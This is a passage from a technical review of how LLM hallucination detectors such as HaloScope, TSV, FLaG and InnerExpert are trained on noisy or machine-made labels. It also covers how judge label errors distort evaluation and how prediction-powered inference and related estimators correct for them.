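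Soft labels cause another problem for absolute error. Over many similar statements, training with cross-entropy fits the average label, while training with absolute error fits the median. Suppose a model gives six of ten similar false statements a confidence of 0.6 and the other four 0.1. The average is 0.4, which correctly suggests "false". The median is 0.6, which wrongly suggests "true" because it doesn't reflect how strongly the model doubted the other four. This can't fully explain absolute error's poor results, because training with squared error also fits the average and did even worse.

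The theorem might not apply even with perfect training, because it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but a language model's confidence is less reliable on some subjects than on others. The experiment therefore suggests that absolute error is a poor default for this network, but it does not test the theorem.

### Labels from the activations themselves

HaloScope, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't ask a model for its opinion. It treats a collection of unlabelled answers as a mixture,

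(1 − π)P_true + πP_hal,

where P_true and P_hal are the distributions of truthful and hallucinated answers and π is the unknown share of hallucinations. The method assumes that hallucinated answers lie unusually far from the average along a few directions in the activations:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each answer, and subtract the average over all answers. Call the result **f**ᵢ for answer i.
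2. Find the k directions **v**₁, …, **v**ₖ along which the activations vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It also gives a number σⱼ for the amount of variation along each direction.
3. Give each answer the score ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ(**f**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ)².
4. Label answers with scores above a threshold T "hallucinated" and the others "truthful".
5. Train a small network on these labels.

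With one direction, **v** = (1, 0), and σ = 1, an answer at (3, 1) scores 9 and an answer at (0.5, 2) scores 0.25. If T is 4, only the answer at (3, 1) counts as hallucinated.

Steps 1 to 3 do not check whether answers are true, and the directions of greatest variation could reflect an answer's topic or length. Information about truth comes from 100 labelled validation answers, which Du and colleagues used to choose the layer, k and T. HaloScope therefore needs labelled answers to decide what its final network should learn, although it does not train the network on them.

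HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 on LLaMA-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The corresponding detector trained on correct labels had an AUROC of 0.810. Du and colleagues also replaced the score in step 3 with other measures and tuned the threshold in the same way. AUROC fell to 0.660 with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and to 0.574 with SelfCheckGPT.

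The small AUROC gap of 0.024 between HaloScope and a detector trained on correct labels is uncertain, because HaloScope's score varies by about as much when its data changes. Its AUROC was 0.755 with 500 unlabelled answers and 0.786 with all 512. On a different random split of the data, it was 0.764.

Step 5 resembles two methods from the theory section, though Du and colleagues do not describe it as noise handling. The network's objective gives equal weight to the two labelled groups, as balanced error does, and class-conditional noise does not change which classifier has the lowest balanced error. The objective also uses the "binary sigmoid loss", which in its usual form is the same as absolute error. Absolute error can therefore work for a detector, at least with definite labels and longer training (50 epochs here).

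However, the errors from step 4 are not class-conditional. The activations determine the score, which determines the label, so answers with the same activations get the same label. A network that learned these labels perfectly would repeat every mistake. The trained network did better than the score alone on all four datasets, so it apparently learned a simpler pattern that was closer to the truth. Du and colleagues did not test other losses, so it is unclear whether their choice of loss helped.

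### A few labelled examples and many pseudo-labels

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, start with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. Their detector, TSV, first changes the model's activations so that the two classes are easier to separate:

1. After the model has written an answer, process the answer again while adding the same vector, λ**v**, to every token's activations at one layer. Let **r** be the resulting activations at the last token of the final layer, scaled to length 1.
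2. Represent each class c by a typical direction **μ**_c, and set the probability of that class to p(c) = exp(κ**μ**_c·**r**) / Σ exp(κ**μ**·**r**), where the sum covers both classes and κ is a constant. Train **v** to give the labelled answers a high probability of their correct class.
3. Give every unlabelled answer a pseudo-label by optimal transport, a method that matches answers to classes at the lowest total cost.
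4. Keep the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels fit the detector's predictions best, add them to the labelled ones, and train again.

In step 3, the pseudo-label is a probability qᵢ(c) for each answer i and class c. The method minimises

Σᵢ Σ_c [−qᵢ(c) ln pᵢ(c) + ε qᵢ(c) ln qᵢ(c)],

with the condition that the overall share of each class must match its share among the labelled examples. The first part keeps the pseudo-labels close to the predictions, and the second stops them from becoming too definite. To solve this, the algorithm raises each predicted probability to the power 1/ε, which is 20 here. It then alternately rescales the numbers so that each answer's probabilities sum to 1 and each class has the required share.

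Suppose the detector gives four answers hallucination probabilities of 0.70, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.30, and a quarter of the labelled answers are hallucinated. Simple rounding would label three of the four "hallucinated". After three rounds of rescaling, the probabilities are about 1.00, 0.44, 0.07 and 0.00, so only one answer is more likely hallucinated than not. Step 4 would then favour the answers that started at 0.70 and 0.30, because their probabilities are closest to 0 or 1.

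Step 4 is a form of small-loss selection, so it too can exclude kinds of hallucination that are rare among the labelled examples.

The table gives AUROC on answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Training data | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Labelled examples and 128 pseudo-labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
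| Reference labels for all training answers | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

The pseudo-labels closed between 50% and 72% of the gap to full labelling. Without the steering vector **v**, Park and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57, with or without pseudo-labels. Most of TSV's performance therefore comes from the vector and the few labelled examples, and pseudo-labelling adds 0.03 to 0.05 to the AUROC.

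Park and colleagues also used more than the 32 labelled examples, because they chose the layer for the vector and other settings using another 100 labelled answers per dataset. They did not report adding those answers to the training data, although Zhu, Shen and colleagues had found that doing so can match more elaborate uses of weak labels.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels need to be

Park and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of noise handling among these systems. They varied how many pseudo-labelled answers the filter kept.

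| Dataset | Answers kept | Correct pseudo-labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 98.4% | 0.840 |
| TruthfulQA | 128 | 95.3% | 0.842 |
| TruthfulQA | Largest number tested | 81.8% | 0.842 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 91.2% | 0.828 |
| TriviaQA | 128 | 89.1% | 0.840 |
| TriviaQA | Largest number tested | 87.0% | 0.810 |

A strict filter made the pseudo-labels more accurate but did not consistently improve the detector. On TruthfulQA, keeping many more answers raised the label error rate from about 5% to 18% without changing AUROC, perhaps because the additional correct labels made up for the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, AUROC fell by 0.03 although the label error rate rose by only two points.

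The smallest selection on TriviaQA shows this even more clearly. All its pseudo-labels were correct, yet AUROC was 0.783, lower than the 0.808 the detector reached without pseudo-labels. The answers a detector is most certain about can be unrepresentative, and training on them may reinforce what it already does.

In another test, Park and colleagues kept the same 128 TruthfulQA answers and reversed some of the correct pseudo-labels. AUROC fell from 0.842 with 5% wrong labels to 0.838 with 10%, 0.822 with 20% and 0.813 with 25%. The detector reached 0.809 without pseudo-labels, so at 25% noise it had lost nearly all of the benefit of using them, though Park and colleagues describe the results as robust. The LLM judge on TRIVIA+ also had an error rate of about 25%, but its errors were not random reversals.

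Matching the class shares had a smaller effect. When the algorithm assumed equal shares, AUROC fell by 0.010 on TruthfulQA and 0.018 on SciQ. Using the true shares worked no better than estimating them from the labelled examples. Park and colleagues suggest that the exact shares matter less because the confidence filter removes the borderline answers whose pseudo-labels depend on them.

### Learning an order instead of labels

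Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, use unlabelled answers more cautiously. Their detector assumes that hallucinations have several causes, so it divides answers among 64 groups that it learns from the data. Each answer x belongs partly to every group. If π_g(x) is its degree of membership in group g and s_g(x) is that group's score for truthfulness, the overall score is

s(x) = ln Σ_g π_g(x) exp[s_g(x)].

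FLaG learns first from labelled answers by comparing pairs and giving the truthful answer in each pair the higher score. In its semi-supervised version, only 20% of the training answers have labels. It then uses the others as follows:

1. For each group, select the 32 unlabelled answers that belong to it most strongly.
2. Take the top and bottom fifths of these answers by the group's own score, which gives six answers in each.
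3. Train the detector to keep the top six above the bottom six in the overall score, with a weight of only 0.05.
4. Change only the weights that compute the groups' scores, and leave the rest of the detector as the labelled answers shaped it.

This method never labels an unlabelled answer "hallucinated". If all 32 answers in a group are truthful, it only encourages an arbitrary order among them, whereas assigning definite pseudo-labels could mark half of them as false. But if the group's scores are in the wrong order, the method reinforces the error.

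Across four datasets, the semi-supervised version had an average AUROC of 0.724 on answers from a Llama model and 0.702 on answers from a Qwen model. With labels for all the training answers, the averages were 0.763 and 0.736. Ye, Li and colleagues removed other components one at a time, but these tests did not include a detector trained on the same 20% of labels without the unlabelled answers, so the benefit of the cautious procedure is unknown.

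Their comparison with older detectors is less favourable to HaloScope and TSV than the comparisons in the original papers. The table gives average AUROC over the four datasets, with every detector trained in the fully supervised setting.

| Detector | Llama-3-8B answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.680 | 0.655 |
| TSV | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| Linear probe | 0.713 | 0.680 |
| FLaG | 0.763 | 0.736 |

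A plain linear probe did better than both HaloScope and TSV. The developers who ran this comparison may have tuned their own detector more carefully than its rivals, though one of them, Haobo Wang, also worked on TSV. The original tests used different versions of the Llama models and different test labels, which could also explain the reversal. The strong results of HaloScope and TSV may therefore depend on the conditions of those original tests.

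### Probes trained on a judge's verdicts

A simpler approach is to have an LLM judge label thousands of answers and train on its verdicts. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, did this with answers by LLaMA-2-7B to questions about Wikipedia passages. They collected labels from three sources:

- A program checks whether the answer contains a reference answer word for word.
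- If it doesn't, the program compares the two by meaning and accepts a similarity of at least 0.72. For questions that the passage can't answer, it instead looks for phrases such as "not enough information".
- Mistral-7B judges whether the passage fully supports the answer.

The main experiments train the probes only on Mistral's verdicts, not on a combination of the sources. Salehmohamed and colleagues record where the judge and the program disagree, but leave blended labels for future work. Estimating each source's error rates with the Dawid-Skene model would be difficult, because the word match and the similarity score rely on the same reference answers and probably share mistakes.

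The sources also appear to measure different things. Similarity to the reference answer had an AUROC of about 0.41 against Mistral's verdicts, which would be only 0.59 if the scale were reversed. This may be partly because some questions have no reference answer, but the relation is too weak to show which source is closer to the truth.

The researchers trained five probes on 10,500 answers and tested them on 5,000 more. AUROC ranged from 0.744 for a probe that averages all the activations to 0.858 for one that processes the tokens within each layer and then compares the layers. To protect against wrong labels, the researchers used only label smoothing, which changes the targets from 1 and 0 to 0.975 and 0.025, and they did not train a probe without it. As with preference labels, smoothing does not remove the bias that wrong labels cause.

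*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses a stronger judge, GLM-5.1, to label individual tokens. Its detector, InnerExpert, works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. InnerExpert measures, for example, the uncertainty in the model's choice of experts and how much the experts' outputs differ.

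To create the training labels, the model answers news questions from 2024 and 2025 twice, once with reference evidence and once without. The judge compares each answer with the evidence and lists the hallucinated phrases. A program then marks every token that overlaps one of those phrases. If the judge misses a phrase, several neighbouring tokens are mislabelled, so a thousand token labels contain much less independent evidence than a thousand separately judged answers.

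Fonseca and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on these labels without treating the noise specially. The best version overall averaged an AUROC of 0.912 for whole answers and 0.753 for tokens on Gemma-4-26B. HaluNet, trained on the same judge's labels, reached 0.901 for whole answers. The test questions included 365 from the first half of 2026, after the training period, so the results do not depend on having seen the same news. But the same judge labeled both the training and test data.

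An automatic judge makes it easy to keep adding training data as new questions and models appear, but more labels from the same judge will not remove its systematic errors.

### Which detectors faced independent labels

Most of these systems are both trained and scored on machine-made labels. The table compares the main tests.

| Detector | Source of training labels | Treatment of label errors | Test labels |
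|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Model's stated confidence | Bootstrapping, symmetric cross-entropy | Known facts or human labels |
| HaloScope | Distance from average activations | Settings tuned on 100 labelled answers | Similarity to a reference answer |
| TSV | 32 or 64 labelled answers, plus pseudo-labels | Matched class shares, confidence filter | Similarity to a reference answer |
| FLaG | Qwen3 judge | Limited use of unlabelled answers | Same judge |
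| Probes by Salehmohamed and colleagues | Mistral-7B judge | Label smoothing | Same judge |
| InnerExpert | GLM-5.1 judge | None | Same judge |

Only IRIS's main test would reliably penalise it for copying its labeller's mistakes. FLaG and InnerExpert have some indirect protection against this, because their developers compared a sample of the judge's labels with human ones. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their human check was small. Ye, Li and colleagues checked 100 labels, and their judge, Qwen3-235B, agreed with people on 99.

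The same check found only 65% agreement between people and BLEURT, the similarity measure that supplies the test labels for HaloScope and TSV. The check covered 100 answers, so the margin of error is about nine points, and BLEURT may work better on the shorter answers in the original tests. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts instead of BLEURT, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B. TSV still did better than the four other detectors in that test, including a probe trained on full labels.

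## Measuring a detector with flawed test labels

Test-label errors unrelated to a detector's scores only pull its AUROC toward 0.5, as explained in the theory section. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that any factor that influences both the scores and the label errors, such as answer length, distorts comparisons between detectors.

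### Rescoring detectors without word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested hallucination detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets. It labelled every answer twice, once with the word-overlap score ROUGE-L (hallucinated if below 0.3) and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

The reference answer to a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence that includes the date gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/13, or 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination. Any answer of six or more words fails against a one-word reference. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

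The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. EigenScore measures how widely the model's activations spread across repeated answers, and eRank measures their spread within one answer.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
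| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The researchers report a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but they divide by the new score. Dividing by the old score gives a drop of about 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance, which is 0.5, so the decline is larger than either percentage suggests. Semantic entropy rose from last place to first in the ranking.

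Mistral's long answers explain much of this. ROUGE counted 7.8% of them as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%, so the two methods disagreed on at least 31% of the answers. Llama's results changed less, and its average AUROC for perplexity over the three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.725.

### How length can beat a perfect detector

On the ROUGE labels, counting words beat every detector in the table. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of 1,000 answers are long, and that 40% of both the long and the short answers are hallucinated. Length is then unrelated to truth, so a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. If ROUGE marks every long answer as hallucinated, along with 180 of the 200 short hallucinations, the length detector's measured AUROC is 0.87, higher than the 0.75 a perfect detector would get.

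Several detectors partly measure length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. An answer's probability also falls with every added word, so detectors based on probability tend to rate long answers as uncertain. Santilli and colleagues found the same problem across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods. Answer length, used as a detector by itself, was competitive with the other methods when the labels came from word overlap but came last when they came from LLM judges.

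*The Illusion of Progress* found that length was still a useful baseline when detectors were scored against the judge's labels. When prompts included worked examples, the average length of Mistral's repeated answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.635 for perplexity. The paper concludes that length can rival or exceed semantic entropy, but semantic entropy had a higher mean here, at 0.732. Developers should therefore report a length baseline alongside their detector's results.

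### How good the replacement labels are

To check the judge, the researchers had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers, deliberately including many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | Chance-corrected agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The accompanying text states that ROUGE has high precision, but the table and the paper's abstract both indicate low precision. The scores imply that people found hallucinations in 70 of the 200 answers, and that ROUGE wrongly flagged 100 of the other 130 while the judge wrongly flagged 24. The researchers chose the sample for its disagreements, so these error rates are not typical. Within the sample, people usually sided with the judge. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers and also found that LLM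 judges agreed best with people.

Lowering ROUGE's cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Valjakka and colleagues found that, at the cut-offs that best matched human labels, most of ROUGE's errors were missed hallucinations rather than false alarms. On Mistral's answers, it missed 83 hallucinations and raised only six false alarms.

A judge's labels also depend on rules unrelated to its accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, whereas *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as truthful. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt included examples, so these two rules would give opposite labels to 22% of its answers.

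### Flawed test labels on TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of label errors more directly by scoring detectors on the correct TRIVIA+ test labels and on the four flawed versions described earlier. The supervised detectors were trained on correct labels. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test labels | Few-shot judge | Optimised prompt | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
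| Correct | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flip | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

When scored against the LLM judge's labels, the few-shot judge looks nearly perfect. It is the same judge with three examples added to its prompt, so it repeats most of the mistakes in the labels. The two judges agreed on 93% of the answers, but would have agreed on about 63% if they had made independent errors at their measured rates.

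F1 also rises because the judge marks too many test answers as hallucinated (47%, compared with a true share of 35%), and F1 tends to be higher when positive labels are more common. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.64 on the judge's labels and 0.52 on the correct ones. This helps explain why the fine-tuned detector's F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.708 while its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%.

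Random flips lowered every score, as expected when label errors are unrelated to the detector's errors. The few-shot judge was 73.8% accurate when scored against correct labels. With 15% of the labels flipped at random, its expected accuracy is 0.85 × 73.8% + 0.15 × 26.2%, or 66.7%. Chen and colleagues measured 65.6%.

The two sets of dissenting labels lowered the few-shot judge's score less than random flips did. When a test label is changed, a detector loses a point if its verdict was right but gains one if its verdict was wrong. The reported accuracies imply that the judge had been wrong on about 43% of the answers whose labels the dissenting-worker scheme changed, compared with 32% for the dissenting-label scheme and 23% for random flips. People and the judge apparently found some of the same answers difficult. A detector's score can therefore barely change even when many test labels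 are wrong.

### Correcting a measured rate

A small trusted set can correct some of these distortions. The simplest case is estimating how often a model hallucinates. The theory section recovered the true share π from the judge's apparent share p, its miss rate m and its false-alarm rate f, as (p − f)/(1 − m − f). This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for it that includes the uncertainty in m and f. Apart from small adjustments to the counts, the 95% margin of error is

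1.96 √[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n_S + π² m(1 − m)/n_H] / (1 − m − f),

where N is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and n_S and n_H are the numbers of sound and hallucinated answers in the trusted set.

Suppose a trusted set has 500 answers. The judge misses 31 of the 175 hallucinations (m = 18%) and wrongly flags 94 of the 325 sound answers (f = 29%). It then flags 4,760 of 10,000 new answers. The corrected estimate of the hallucination rate among the new answers is 35%, with an interval from about 28% to 42%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating m and f, so collecting more of the judge's verdicts would hardly narrow the interval.

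If the trusted set is a random sample, it gives a more precise estimate on its own. Its 175 hallucinations in 500 answers also imply a rate of 35%, with a margin of only ±4.2 points. The correction uses the trusted set to measure the judge's errors but does not use the set's own hallucination rate.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, and resamples whole papers to calculate its intervals because pairs from the same paper may be related. A developer with several answers about each passage should likewise resample whole passages.

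### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use both kinds of information in the trusted set. If f(x) is 1 when the judge flags answer x and y is 1 when the answer is really hallucinated, their estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ],

where the first sum covers the N new answers and the second covers the n trusted ones. The second term, called the rectifier, measures how far the judge's overall rate is off. In the example, the judge flags 47.6% of the trusted answers although only 35% are hallucinated, so the estimate is 47.6% − 12.6% = 35%.

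The 95% margin is 1.96 √(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N), where σ²_d is the variance of f(x) − y and σ²_f is the variance of f(x). Here it is ±4.4 points, slightly worse than using the trusted set alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

(true rate in trusted set) + λ × (judge's rate on new answers − judge's rate on trusted answers).

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it equals the original estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the best λ as approximately π(1 − π)(1 − m − f)/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.49 for this judge.

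The table also includes a more accurate judge, GPT-5-mini. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared its labels with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The judge missed 0.5% of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the correct ones. Its error rates on other datasets could be higher.

| Method (500 trusted answers, 10,000 new ones) | TRIVIA+ judge | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
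| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 47.6% ± 1.0 | 40.4% ± 1.0 |
| Trusted set alone | 35% ± 4.2 | 35% ± 4.2 |
| Correction with m and f | 35% ± 7.3 | 35% ± 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35% ± 4.4 | 35% ± 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 35% ± 3.6 | 35% ± 2.1 |

The uncorrected rates are wrong, even though they have the narrowest margins of error. With the TRIVIA+ judge, PPI++ makes an estimate from the 500 trusted labels as precise as one from about 660, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts replace only about 160 human labels.

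Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the judge's errors to depend only on the true class. It still works if the judge errs more on long passages, for example, as long as the trusted and new answers are random samples from the same source. The judge must also be independent of the trusted answers, so a developer should not use them to tune the judge's prompt.

The method fails if the developer picks the trusted answers so that half are hallucinated. The rectifier then shrinks to 5.6 points, and the estimate becomes 42% instead of 35%. Correction with m and f still gives 35%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason.

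### Error rates that shift between models

A judge's error rates may differ between the models it grades. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 300 answers from each of three models. With a prompt about factual correctness, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 6% of the sound answers from Gemma-2-9B but 22% of those from Mistral-7B. With a faithfulness-style prompt, the rates were 37% and 80%.

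Suppose a developer measures the judge's error rates on Gemma's answers, with the prompt about factual correctness, and uses them to correct the judge's results on Mistral's. The judge flags 53.7% of Mistral's answers, and the correction raises this to 63%, although people found hallucinations in only 51%. The correction also widens the estimated gap between the models from 19 points to 25, when the true gap is 13.

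Fiedler found a case in which a shared correction reversed the result. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. When the correction was applied to one judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). This judge's 1 − m − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

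PPI++ uses trusted labels for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's quality did not differ detectably between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer comparing models therefore needs trusted labels for each one, and should be cautious about any correction when 1 − m − f is small.

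### Testing whether a model is good enough

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model hallucinates less often than some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert this limit into one for the judge's verdicts. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of α′ = f + (1 − m − f)α. To keep the risk of wrongly approving a model at about 5%, the developer approves it only if the judge flags a smaller share than

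α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² m(1 − m)/n_H + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n_S].

The subtracted term makes the test stricter when the trusted set is small. Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrongly approving a model is at most the chosen level plus an error term that shrinks as both datasets grow. The theorem does not quantify this error term, although they describe the result as a finite-sample guarantee. The proof relies on normal approximations, which can be inaccurate for very small trusted sets or rare failures.

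This protection can make it hard to approve a good model. Suppose the limit is 10%, the model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, and the trusted set has 25 hallucinated and 475 sound answers. With the TRIVIA+ judge's error rates, α′ is 34.3% and the threshold is 30.8%. The judge would flag about 31.6% of the model's answers, so the model would pass only about 36% of the time. A test on the 500 trusted answers alone would approve the model more than 99% of the time.

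Most of this loss comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If the developer knew them exactly, the same 10,000 verdicts would nearly always be enough to approve the model. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". They also derive the conditions under which using the judge's verdicts improves on direct testing. In this example, even a judge that never missed a hallucination would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 5% of sound answers to be an improvement.

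In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved good models more often than their test did. But their method shows how m and f affect the result, which helps developers choose a judge. Using the same trusted labels to choose a judge and estimate its error rates, however, raises the risk of approving a bad model.

### Correcting a detector's own score

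Correcting a detector's precision is harder than correcting a model's hallucination rate, because the detector's errors may be related to those of the judge that labeled the test set. On TRIVIA+, the detector, a few-shot judge, flagged about 325 test answers, and the LLM judge's labels marked 90% of them as hallucinated. Correcting this figure with the LLM judge's average error rates gives (0.90 − 0.29)/0.53, or 115%, which is impossible. The true precision was 58.5%. The LLM judge's false-alarm rate is much higher among answers that a similar judge has flagged, so its average rate doesn't apply to them.

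Prediction-powered inference can correct an estimate of the detector's accuracy for errors in the judge's labels. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector agrees with the judge's label and y be 1 if it agrees with the trusted label, with each 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of f(x) over the judge-labelled examples, minus the average of f(x) − y over the trusted set. If the rates on the trusted set match the test results, the estimate using the few-shot judge's labels is 93.0% − (93.0% − 73.8%) = 73.8%.

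The estimate is correct, but the judge's labels add almost nothing to its precision. Because the detector repeats the judge's mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that the detector is right. Even with PPI++ and 10,000 of the judge's verdicts, 500 trusted labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 520 trusted labels alone. Developers who build a detector from the same model that supplies the test labels therefore need enough trusted labels to measure the detector's accuracy without the judge.
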